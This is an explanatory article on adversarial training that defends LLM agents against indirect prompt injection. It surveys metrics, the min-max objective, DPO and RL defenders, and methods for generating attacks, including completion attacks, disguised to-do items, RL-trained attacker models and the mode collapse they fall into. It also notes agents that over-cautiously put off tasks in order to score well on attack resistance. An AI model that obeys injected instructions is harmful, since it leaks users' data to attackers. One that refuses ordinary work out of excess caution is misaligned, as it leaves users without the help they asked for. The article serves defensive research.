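# Adversarial training for LLM agents and the attacks it fails to anticipate

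## What is adversarial training, and what does it protect an LLM agent against?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers generate attacks on the model, then update its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it learns to resist them. Researchers first made this practical for image classifiers in the mid-2010s. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now use it on LLM agents, which are large language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a browser, an email client or a terminal. For these agents, the training mostly targets indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it from the user's task.

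### The agent loop and the injected instruction

An agent works in a loop. The model starts with a system prompt from the developer and a task from the user. It writes some reasoning and calls a tool, then ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model repeats these steps with the longer input until it answers without calling a tool. *ReAct* (2022) introduced this alternation of reasoning and action as a way of prompting language models. Only the tool calls change anything outside the model, so an attacker wants to control them.

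OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a simple example. A user asks the agent to summarise the key points of their unread email. One message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The agent has to open that message to do its job, which puts the attacker's instruction in the same stream of text as the user's request. Developers label tool results so that the model can tell them apart from the user's words, and well-written software prevents an attacker from forging the label. But the label is also just input, so the model still has to learn to act on it.

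*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Until then, most people had assumed that a chatbot's attacker was the person typing into it. The paper showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human reader, could steer the Bing chatbot when it read the page. Real attackers have since used similar methods. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which someone opened a GitHub issue with a specially written title, and a coding agent that read the title ran the attacker's code.

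Injection differs from the better-known jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful, and the model can simply refuse. An agent facing an injection has to ignore the malicious instruction but still use the data around it, because an innocent user is waiting for a summary of that data.

Instructions and data are sometimes hard to tell apart. If the user says "pay the bill in this file", the agent must act on the account number and amount it finds there. An attacker has more room when the user leaves more open. On the banking tasks of *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates injections, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user delegated most, and 13.9% of the time when the user spelled everything out. Chen and colleagues set aside cases where the agent ought to follow instructions in the data, and they assume that the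 agent knows which inputs to trust. These restrictions make the problem tractable, but they probably exclude plenty of office work.

### Measuring resistance without rewarding inaction

One number cannot describe how well an agent copes with all this. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a test environment with simulated email, Slack, travel and banking tools, use three:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.
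- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no attack is present.
- Utility under attack is the share of user tasks it completes while an attack is present.

Suppose a developer runs the email agent eight times, and the inbox contains the malicious message in four of those runs. The results here are invented.

| Run | Malicious email in inbox | Summary delivered | Tax documents forwarded |
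|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | no | yes |
| 8 | yes | no | no |

Benign utility is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The agent forwarded the documents in two of the four attacked runs, so the ASR is 50%. Papers use the name "utility under attack" for two different measures, which count run 6 differently because the agent did both the user's task and the attacker's. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would count it as a completed user task, which gives 50%. Debenedetti and colleagues require the agent to finish the task without adversarial side effects, so only run 5 qualifies and the figure is 25%.

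An agent that instead stops at the first tool result, whatever it contains, has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, the best possible score, because it never forwards anything. But it also never writes a summary, so its benign utility and utility under attack are both 0%.

Nobody would ship that agent, but real systems drift towards it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt, and no attack succeeded. In those runs, however, the agent had often put off financial actions that the user had not fully specified. The prompt was then changed to tell the agent that it had enough information to act, so that this caution would not be mistaken for resistance to the attacks.

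Filters can do the same damage. He and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a classifier that discards any tool result it flags, on the small open model Qwen3-4B. Against an attack that imitates chat formatting, it cut ASR from 46.19% to 0.24%, but it also cut utility under attack from 31.90% to 16.19% because it discarded useful data along with the injection. Benign utility stayed at 63.92%, slightly above the undefended model's, so a developer who checked only ASR and benign utility would have missed the problem. In *AutoDojo*, another detector, PIGuard, did lower benign utility, from 89.5% to 54.4%, while bringing ASR on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero.

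A verifier, which can be a program or a model, decides whether each cell of such a table is a yes or a no. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote code that inspects the simulated inbox or bank account after the run. They avoided using a language model as the judge because a good enough injection might hijack it too.

Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. Some studies report the share of individual attempts that work, and others the share of tasks on which at least one attempt works. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker with 100 tries would get through about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the two measures still differ widely, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, for example, gives an attack success rate of 2.0% for 15 attempts against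 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

### The min-max objective

The theory behind adversarial training comes from image classification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every pixel of an image by a small fixed amount, in whichever direction raised the classifier's error. They found that direction with one quick calculation of the gradient, which measures how the error responds to each pixel. One type of network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered in this way. When they trained it on a loss that counted clean and altered images equally, recomputing the alterations as the network changed, its error on altered digits fell to 17.9%.

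Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what such training is trying to achieve:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the attacker's change to the image. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum represents the attack, a search for the permitted change that raises this model's loss the most. The outer part represents training, which selects the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over images.

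If the loss stays small even at the maximum, then no attack in $S$ fools the model. This guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside $S$, and it holds only if the search found the maximum. Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence that it did for images. They restarted their gradient search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers, though they conceded that isolated worse points might exist. Even so, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their best model classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

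The same formula carries over to an agent with a change of letters:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,g)}\left[\max_{a \in S} L(\theta,\, u,\, g,\, a)\right]$$

Now $u$ is the user's task, $g$ is the attacker's goal and $a$ is the injected text. The loss can be 1 minus the reward that He and colleagues describe. That reward is 1 if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. Of the four attacked runs in the table, only run 5 earns a reward of 1.

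The inner maximum is much harder to find for text, though, because a word can't be changed by a fraction the way a pixel can. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason that finding attacks for language models takes so much more computation than finding adversarial images. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes a substitute that takes less computation, which perturbs the model's internal numerical representation of the words instead of the words themselves. An attacker who can only send email has no access to those numbers, so the method depends on resistance to these perturbations carrying over to ordinary text. Much of it did carry over in the work that the paper reviews.

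Tool calls also make attacks harder to find, because gradients can't pass through ordinary software such as an email client. The gradient-based methods that worked so well on images therefore don't directly apply to a whole agent run, and attacks have to be found by trial and error. OpenAI notes that a serious attack may need to steer an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, with success visible only near the end.

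Even $S$ is harder to write down. In image research, it typically limited how far each pixel could move, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that research on language models almost always leaves the attacker's text unbounded. For agents, developers rely instead on a threat model, which states what the attacker can see, edit and aim for. In *GPT-Red*, an account of adversarial training at OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change a single tool response or some unprivileged files in each run, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. Within such rules, which take the place of the pixel limit, developers approximate the maximum, usually with an attacker model, which is a language model that they prompt, or train by reinforcement learning, to write injections.

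### Updating the defender

Once developers have a set of attacks, they update the weights of the agent under attack, which the literature calls the defender. They have three main ways to do this.

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a correct answer to copy. The developer runs the email agent on a clean inbox and records its actions, then adds the malicious message to the inbox and trains the model to produce the same actions. The model has a clear target at every step, but the recording shows only one good sequence of actions, and the model gets no feedback on what to do if it departs from it.

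Preference optimisation uses a pair of answers. Meta-SecAlign, a defended model that many later papers use as a baseline, shows how developers can build such pairs cheaply. They take an ordinary task with some data attached and insert the instruction from a second task into the data. The preferred response, $y_w$, is what the undefended model writes for the first task on clean data. The rejected response, $y_l$, is what it writes for the inserted one. In the email case these would be the summary and the forwarding. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Meta-SecAlign uses, then minimises

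$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the input with the injection in it, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before training. The score $s(y)$ is positive when the response has become likelier since training began, and negative when it has become less likely. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how tightly the copy holds the model back. The loss falls as the model, measured against its old self, shifts probability from forwarding to summarising.

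The frozen copy is meant to preserve the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues noticed that it also does harm, because it too receives the injected email and tends to follow the instructions in it. Training therefore keeps the model close to the behaviour it should lose. They instead give the frozen copy the clean inbox. With the same training attacks, this change lowered the success of three strong attacks by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with DPO.

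In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task several times without an example answer to copy, a verifier scores each finished run, and the update makes the actions in above-average runs more likely. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent +1 for finishing the task and −1 for either leaking the user's data or failing the task, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by stopping early. It drops any group of attempts that all scored the same, since the agent can't learn from them. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 by reinforcement learning on injections placed in simulated web content.

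He and colleagues compared fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same stock of attacks. The undefended model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a benign utility of 40.21%, which fell to 15.46% after fine-tuning and 29.90% after reinforcement learning. Under the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks, however, the fine-tuned agent had the lower ASR, 15% compared with 25%. With 40 attacked tasks, that is a difference of four tasks, which is too small to rely on. The loss of utility, measured on 97 tasks, looks reliable. He and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning also reduced utility because the agent gets only a single score at the end. An agent that resists the injection but gives up on the summary (run 8) gets the same zero as one that forwards the documents (run 7), although the two mistakes call for opposite corrections.

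### Static, adaptive and held-out attacks

The developer's choice of test attacks can matter more than any choice of training method. A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the target. An adaptive attack does change, and He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adaptive attacker. One knows the defence and designs around it, while the other queries the agent repeatedly and revises the injection after each failure. A held-out attack, whether static or adaptive, is one that the developer reserves for testing.

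*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on a fixed set of known injections that worked on some earlier model when they were published. Debenedetti and colleagues had similarly argued that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack. For example, Meta-SecAlign's developers reported single-digit attack success rates on static attacks, but Chen and colleagues reported a rate above 95% under the strongest adaptive attacks.

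Adaptive attacks also vary in strength. He et al. attacked an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign with two search methods that revise their injections, allowing about 250 attempts per task, and reached an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 12.5%. Their attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters. The two papers may have used different tasks and defended models, so the comparison is loose, but a low ASR under a weak attacker is poor evidence of safety.

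### How the objective fails in practice

All of this comes back to the expression $\max_{a \in S}$, which can go wrong in three places.

The search inside $S$ may be too weak. Suppose the attacker model finds that it can fool the email agent by pretending that the summary is already finished. It may then write thousands of variations on that one idea, a tendency known as mode collapse. The agent learns to resist this trick, but the attacker model never writes a message that disguises the order as an item on the agent's own to-do list, even though $S$ includes such messages. When a real attacker later uses that disguise, the agent sends out the tax documents.

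The set $S$ of attacks allowed in training may itself be too small. If the attacker can change only one tool response per run, training can never include an attack that splits its instruction between an email and a calendar entry, each harmless on its own. More computing power does not help, because the search stays within $S$. Only a wider threat model would include such attacks.

Or $S$ may grow after training ends. The company might connect the email agent to a shared drive, or let it look at pictures in messages when it previously read only text. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that new input types could open new routes for injection. A threat model that was accurate during training is then out of date, and the developer has to train again.

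After a successful attack, a developer can usually tell these cases apart by asking whether the attacker model could have produced the attack under the rules and, if not, whether the attack was possible at all at the time of training. New techniques are easy to misclassify. If someone invents a trick next year that needs only text in a single email, then $S$ already contained it and the search missed it, even though it will look as though the world has changed.

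## How are the training attacks collected, written and learned?

Developers can build attacks for adversarial training from templates, collect them from people, prompt a language model to write them, generate them by evolutionary search, or train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The methods later in this list replace human writing with computation and produce attacks tailored more closely to the target.

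### Templates

The easiest way to create training attacks does not require an attacker. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) took a public collection of ordinary tasks with answers and pasted the instruction from one task into the text of another, as Meta-SecAlign later did. For example, the model might be asked to summarise an email that ends by asking whether dinosaurs exist.

The researchers left half of the collection unchanged, added a bare instruction to a quarter, and added a completion attack to the remaining quarter. A completion attack imitates a finished answer to the user's task, then presents the attacker's instruction as the next task. Joining strings takes almost no computation, and 10,000 tasks would give nearly 100 million pairs. But all of those attacks would use one of the two strategies the researchers chose.

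They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the original answer despite the pasted instruction. They then tested the models on 208 other tasks, with an injection that told the model to print a fixed phrase. Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, but two automated attacks succeeded more often. TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the injection, succeeded 9% of the time against the trained Llama and 36% against the trained Mistral. GCG, which uses the target's own gradients to choose a string of tokens, succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral. About two thirds of TAP's injections were close in meaning to the user's task. The models had never trained on anything similar, because a template ignores the user's task.

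Sizhe Chen, who led StruQ, kept its templates in *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) but switched the training method to preference optimisation. The original collection already had an answer to each pasted instruction, and this served as the rejected response. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest automated attack succeeded 8% of the time after SecAlign training and 45% after StruQ training. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 1% and 27%. The training attacks had barely changed (90% bare instructions and 10% completion attacks), so the gain probably came from the training method. The researchers did not train on GCG attacks because each took over 30 minutes to generate, or more than 500 hours for a thousand.

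Both projects put every injection at the end of the text, in training and in their main tests, so those tests didn't reveal that a model could learn to ignore whatever instruction came last. This happened when Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the SecAlign recipe to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. In an agent's input, the user's request comes after the system prompt, so the model ignored the user and could return an empty answer. Its benign utility on AgentDojo fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

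To remedy this, the researchers put 45% of the injections at the start of the text and 45% at the end, and kept the other 10% as completion attacks. They also had the undefended model write the training answers itself, so that it would learn to resist injections without picking up another model's style. Benign utility was 84.5% with both changes and 15.5% with either one alone.

Benign utility on the Llama model was 59.8% without the defense and 84.5% with it, but this gain overstates the method's benefit because training happened to stop that particular model from repeating tool calls and from failing to make them at all. The method's developers could not work out why. On Qwen3.6-27B, benign utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

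Training on these crude attacks protected agents surprisingly well, even though the training set consisted of general-purpose instructions. The 70B model's ASR fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent, which tests a single decision after the model reads a poisoned tool result. However, those test attacks were static. When Chen and colleagues ran GCG against Meta-SecAlign-70B on simple text tasks, it succeeded 47.1% of the time.

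### Attacks written by people

People can invent strategies that no template contains, but hiring them is expensive. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, recruited 127 remote workers to attack GPT-5-Mini before and after defensive training. The workers received base pay plus a share of a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type they broke. They could revise their attacks as often as they liked.

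Human attackers succeeded against the untrained model on 36.2% of 271 tasks, making about 33 attempts per task. Against the trained model, they succeeded on 11.7% of 265 tasks, making about 52 attempts per task. That is roughly 90 attempts per successful task before training and 450 after. Successful human attacks therefore become scarcer as the model improves and needs harder attacks to train on.

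Guo and colleagues used these attacks only for testing. BIPIA, a defence from about the same time as StruQ, did train on hand-written malicious examples, and Chen and colleagues presented StruQ's string-joining as an alternative that takes less work. Attacks written by people can also be hard to reuse. One of StruQ's tests used 20 successful injections from HackAPrompt, a public competition. The researchers had to keep the competition's original tasks because the contestants had written their attacks for those exact instructions.

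The organiser's choices also limit the variety of attacks, because workers attack the tasks they are given and tend to look for whatever earns the bounty. Attacks observed in the wild, such as the GitHub issue title that made a coding agent run an attacker's code, avoid that bias. But developers can collect them only after someone has used them and someone has noticed.

### Attacks written by a prompted model

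Unlike templates, a language model can write attacks for each task separately. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, used this approach to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's system prompt first, then the user's message, then tool results. For tasks such as summarising a text, they showed a model a few example injections and asked it to write new ones.

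They wanted the defender to answer as if it had never seen the injection. To get such answers, they ran a model with an extra warning to treat any instruction in the text as data, then trained the defender to give the same answers without the warning. For injections in web search results, they also trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for confusing the model.

To test how well the training would generalize, they left out some attack types, including injections from any tool other than the browser. Robustness to the omitted types still rose by as much as 34%. However, they assumed that the model should ignore every instruction it finds on a web page or in a tool result, which would be too strict for an agent that has to follow a recipe or an installation guide.

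In IH-Challenge, an attacker model writes attacks while the defender trains. Each task contains a trusted instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, a slot for an untrusted message, and a short Python program that checks the defender's reply. The attacker, which has no safety guardrails, proposes a message for the slot. A tool runs the current defender on that message and reports whether the reply passed the check. The attacker then revises the message until it stops or runs out of tool calls. The defender answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that obey the trusted instruction.

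The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks still get harder, because it has to get past a defender that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the tasks easy. If a task involved counting a few words, the attacker could win by making the defender count thousands, and the defender would then practise arithmetic instead of resisting attacks.

The trained GPT-5-Mini followed the trusted instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 benchmarks, up from 84.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of static injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. Despite the perfect score on static injections, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the finished model gradually succeeded more often.

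SecPO combines prompted attacks with preference training. For each example in a batch, a prompted attacker model proposes several rewordings of a template attack. The current defender responds to each one, and a judge model scores how far the response followed the injection. Only the highest-scoring rewording is used in the update. Chen and colleagues needed 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, to train an 8-billion-parameter model this way. They released the resulting attacks so other developers can train on them without repeating the search, but the released attacks don't adapt to the model being trained.

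People still shape the attacker's prompt, the tasks and the checker. IH-Challenge prompts its attacker for several attack strategies, and SecPO starts its search from a template. Using Python checkers also excludes any attack whose success a short program cannot check.

### Evolutionary search

In an evolutionary search, the developer keeps a pool of injections and tests them on the agent. A language model writes variations on the best ones, the weaker ones drop out, and the cycle repeats. *The Attacker Moves Second* used this kind of search.

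In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) rebuilt that search from its published description and compared it with AutoInject, their own reinforcement-learning attacker. The two methods were about equal against two 4-billion-parameter models, at 40.0% and 42.5% on Qwen3-4B and 35.0% each on Gemma3-4B. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo's banking tasks, evolutionary search reached 13.9% and AutoInject 36.57%. The result suggests that learning helps more when the target is harder, although the rebuilt search may be weaker than the original, whose code was not public.

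Both methods had similar budgets. AutoInject's was 260 agent runs for each pairing of a user task with an attacker's goal. AgentDojo has 949 such pairings, so covering them all could take almost 247,000 runs. Each search yields perhaps one good injection, and the next pairing needs a new search.

The starting pool of attacks strongly affects the results. The optimiser in *AutoDojo* started with attacks from two earlier methods and used a language model to improve them. It reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 52.4% on undefended agents, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier attack with the same number of runs. But a good starting pool can encourage mode collapse.

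### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates the attacker model's own weights, so a trick that it discovers on one task can help on the next. Recent work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several injections written for the same case. For the email agent, one update works as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the user's task and the attacker's goal, which is to have the tax documents forwarded. It writes eight injections.
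2. The developer puts each injection into a separate copy of the inbox and runs the agent on it.
3. A verifier gives the injection a reward of 1 if the agent forwarded the documents and 0 if it did not.
4. The developer converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better that injection did than the rest of its group.
5. The update makes injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit prevents the model from changing too much at once.

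Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, define the advantage of injection $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the group's standard deviation. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose that two of the eight injections succeed. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is

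$$\sigma_r = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times (1 - 0.25)^2 + 6 \times (0 - 0.25)^2}{8}} \approx 0.433$$

Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update pushes the attacker strongly towards the two injections that worked and weakly away from each of the other six.

Now suppose that all eight fail. Every reward is 0 and so is the average, which makes every advantage 0 as well. The developer has paid for eight agent runs, and the attacker has learned nothing about which injection came closest. (A group in which all eight succeed is equally uninformative.)

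Against a well-defended agent, most groups of injections contain no successes. In groups of eight, about 92% contain none if each injection has a 1% chance of success, and about 99% contain none if the chance is 0.1%.

### Learning when almost every attack fails

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Trained with plain GRPO, their attacker reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 60% against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B but stayed near zero against defended models. Training it on the undefended model first did not help, because the attacker learned tricks that worked only on that model.

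RL-Hammer, the method Wen and colleagues developed, attacks an easy model and a defended model at the same time. An injection earns a reward of 1 if it fools both, $\alpha$ if it fools only the defended one, and $1 - \alpha$ if it fools only the easy one, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Rewards can now differ within a group even when every injection fails against the defended model. If two of the eight injections fool the easy model, their advantages are 1.73 again. The method relies on some of the tricks that fool the easy model also working on the defended one, which Wen and colleagues had seen happen partway through training on the easy model. They also removed the usual penalty for the attacker drifting from its original model, since an attacker has no other abilities to preserve.

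PISmith needs only one target. Yin and colleagues found that an attacker trained with plain GRPO repeated the wording of the few injections that worked and eventually stopped exploring. They track exploration with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. PISmith rewards higher entropy only when entropy has fallen below a set level, because a constant reward would push the attacker towards incoherent text. This reward is larger when successes are rare.

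PISmith also multiplies the advantage of rare successes by up to about five. A single success in a group of eight normally has an advantage of 2.65. A multiplier of four raises that to 10.6 and leaves each failure at −0.38. Multiplying doesn't help a group with no successes, so the attacker depends on the entropy reward to find the first one. Yin and colleagues' tests on Meta-SecAlign-8B are consistent with this explanation. The full method succeeded in 87% of single attempts, compared with 57% without the multiplier and 9% without the entropy reward.

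AutoInject learns from failed injections. A feedback model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each new injection with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. AutoInject adds this estimate to the reward, so failed injections can receive different rewards.

When every attack fails, the normalising step can give the feedback model's estimates as much influence on the attacker as a real success would have, whether or not they are right. Suppose the feedback model gives seven failed injections a score of 0.3 and an eighth a score of 0.7, and the runs are otherwise equal. The eighth then has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single real success would have. The estimates do seem useful. Without them, ASR against GPT-5-nano on the banking tasks fell from 36.57% to 25.00%. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, where real successes were common, it fell only from 97.69%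 to 95.14%.

| Method | Remedy for sparse rewards | ASR against defended models |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer (Wen and colleagues) | Attack an easy model at the same time | InjecAgent: 98% on Meta-SecAlign-8B, 72% on GPT-5 |
| PISmith (Yin and colleagues) | Reward entropy and give rare successes more weight | 13 text benchmarks: 87% on Meta-SecAlign-8B; InjecAgent: 95% on GPT-5-nano |
| AutoInject (Chen and colleagues) | Compare each injection with the best so far | AgentDojo: 21.88% on Meta-SecAlign-70B (hardest tasks only), 11.49% on GPT-5-nano |

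These figures can't be used to rank the methods because the tests differ so much. In RL-Hammer's InjecAgent tests, the agent had only two tools, one of which was the tool the attacker wanted it to use. In AgentDojo, the agent must pick the right tool from many and fill in details such as the exact amount of a transfer. PISmith's single-attempt ASR against GPT-5-nano was 95% on InjecAgent but 24% on AgentDojo. Even a perfect injection would not reach 100% on AgentDojo. GPT-4o carried out only 63% of the attacker's instructions when Wen and colleagues presented them as the user's own, and RL-Hammer's injections reached 51%.

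Yin and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training RL-Hammer and PISmith from the same starting model on the same data. PISmith scored 87% on the 13 text benchmarks, while RL-Hammer scored 48%. On InjecAgent, the two were almost equal against Meta-SecAlign-8B, at 99% and 98%. This comparison doesn't test whether a more successful attacker also provides better training data.

Training an attacker takes a lot of computation, but the trained attacker can then write as many injections as the developer wants with little more. RL-Hammer used 310 training goals, eight injections per goal and 40 passes through the data, or about 99,000 injections, each tried on at least two models. However, one training run usually settles on one attack strategy. Wen and colleagues noted that they could sometimes discard the attacker and wrap the same opening and closing sentences around any goal. Runs with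 different random seeds settled on different strategies, so a developer who wants variety may need several runs.

The developer's choices also affect which attacks the attacker finds. When Yin and colleagues added GitHub tasks from another benchmark to PISmith's training, PISmith's single-attempt attack success rate against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52%. AutoInject's attacks kept repeating one word pattern, which Chen, Zhang and Tramèr traced to the examples in the attacker's prompt.

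### From successful attacks to training data

To train the defender on a successful attack, the developer needs either a correct answer for it to copy or a reliable way to score its answers. For the instruction hierarchy, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-4 check the collected answers and discarded any that obeyed the injection despite the warning. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to avoid such a judge. Each training example contains two conflicting text-processing instructions, and ordinary Python code carries them out separately to produce an exact preferred answer and an exact rejected one.

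Guo and colleagues also had to filter the checkers, because a language model had written them and a faulty checker would reward the defender for the wrong behaviour. For each task, the model also wrote some replies that should pass and some that should fail. The researchers kept only the tasks whose checker sorted these replies correctly, then reviewed those tasks by hand.

If the defender learns by group-relative updates, training also filters the attacks, because those that always fail or always succeed provide no learning signal. Attacks that sometimes work are the most useful. Preference training can use any attack, because the developer supplies both the preferred and rejected answers in advance.

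Removing near-duplicates gets much less attention. For variety, StruQ and SecAlign rely on random pairing and, in their completion attacks, a large stock of fake delimiters. Guo and colleagues rely instead on the request in the attacker's prompt. None of the three describes a check for repeated strategies.

Such a check would be hard to automate. Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for writing injections that differed from one another. When they measured overlap in wording, the attacker changed capitalization and shuffled phrases. When they measured similarity of meaning, it put an irrelevant question in front of the same attack. Its diversity scores improved but its strategy stayed the same, so a filter based on those measures would have kept all the near-duplicates.

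Developers also mix in clean tasks so that the defender doesn't learn to treat everything as an attack. StruQ's training set was at least half clean. Guo and colleagues added a small set of ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, and a set of harmless requests reworded to look forbidden. In one such request, the system prompt contains a password and a note that it is not confidential, so the defender fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

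Leaving out the harmless lookalikes raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the defender's score for answering legitimate requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with the full mixture, training lowered GPT-5-Mini's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model on everyday chat requests from 71% to 66%.

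## What does training the attacker and the agent together add?

An attack that works on one version of an agent may fail on the next. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 successful injections against the email agent and trains the agent until only 20 of them still work. Further training on the other 980 would improve the agent very little. The training has also changed the agent's weights, so injections that failed before may now succeed. The developer has to attack the new version to find them.

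The usual remedy is to train the two models in turns. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe this as a loop: train an attacker model on the current defender, train the defender on the resulting attacks, and repeat. Co-training, or self-play, shortens each turn, often to a single update, so that each model learns from the other's current behaviour. The defender then keeps training on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, and the attacker can't rely on one attack strategy for long.

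Much of this work began with chatbots, where the attacker model writes jailbreaks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both attacker and defender. For comparison, they trained another attacker against a frozen defender, then had GPT-4o sort the attacks by tactic. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

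Self-play also improved the defender. Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a public collection, succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-14B, 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2% after self-play.

The extra variety may not last, however. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much an attacker's jailbreaks for the same request differed in meaning, relative to those it wrote before training. After 12 updates, the attacker kept 89% of its original spread with a co-trained defender and 50% with a frozen one. After 24 updates, the figures were 55% and 52%. Each condition had only one run, but three earlier co-training runs, described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), ended at 61% to 63%. Co-training seems to have delayed the narrowing without preventing it. Each defender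 update was only about 12 optimiser steps, and a defender that changed faster might have given a different result.

### Cycling and forgetting

A defender trained against only the latest attacker can also cycle between the same weaknesses, losing its resistance to old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. Suppose strategy A against the email agent is the completion attack, and strategy B disguises the instruction as an item on the agent's to-do list. In the invented training run below, the developer measures both strategies after every round.

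| Round | Strategy the attacker uses | ASR of A after the round | ASR of B after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | A | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | B | 40% | 5% |
| 3 | A | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | B | 40% | 5% |

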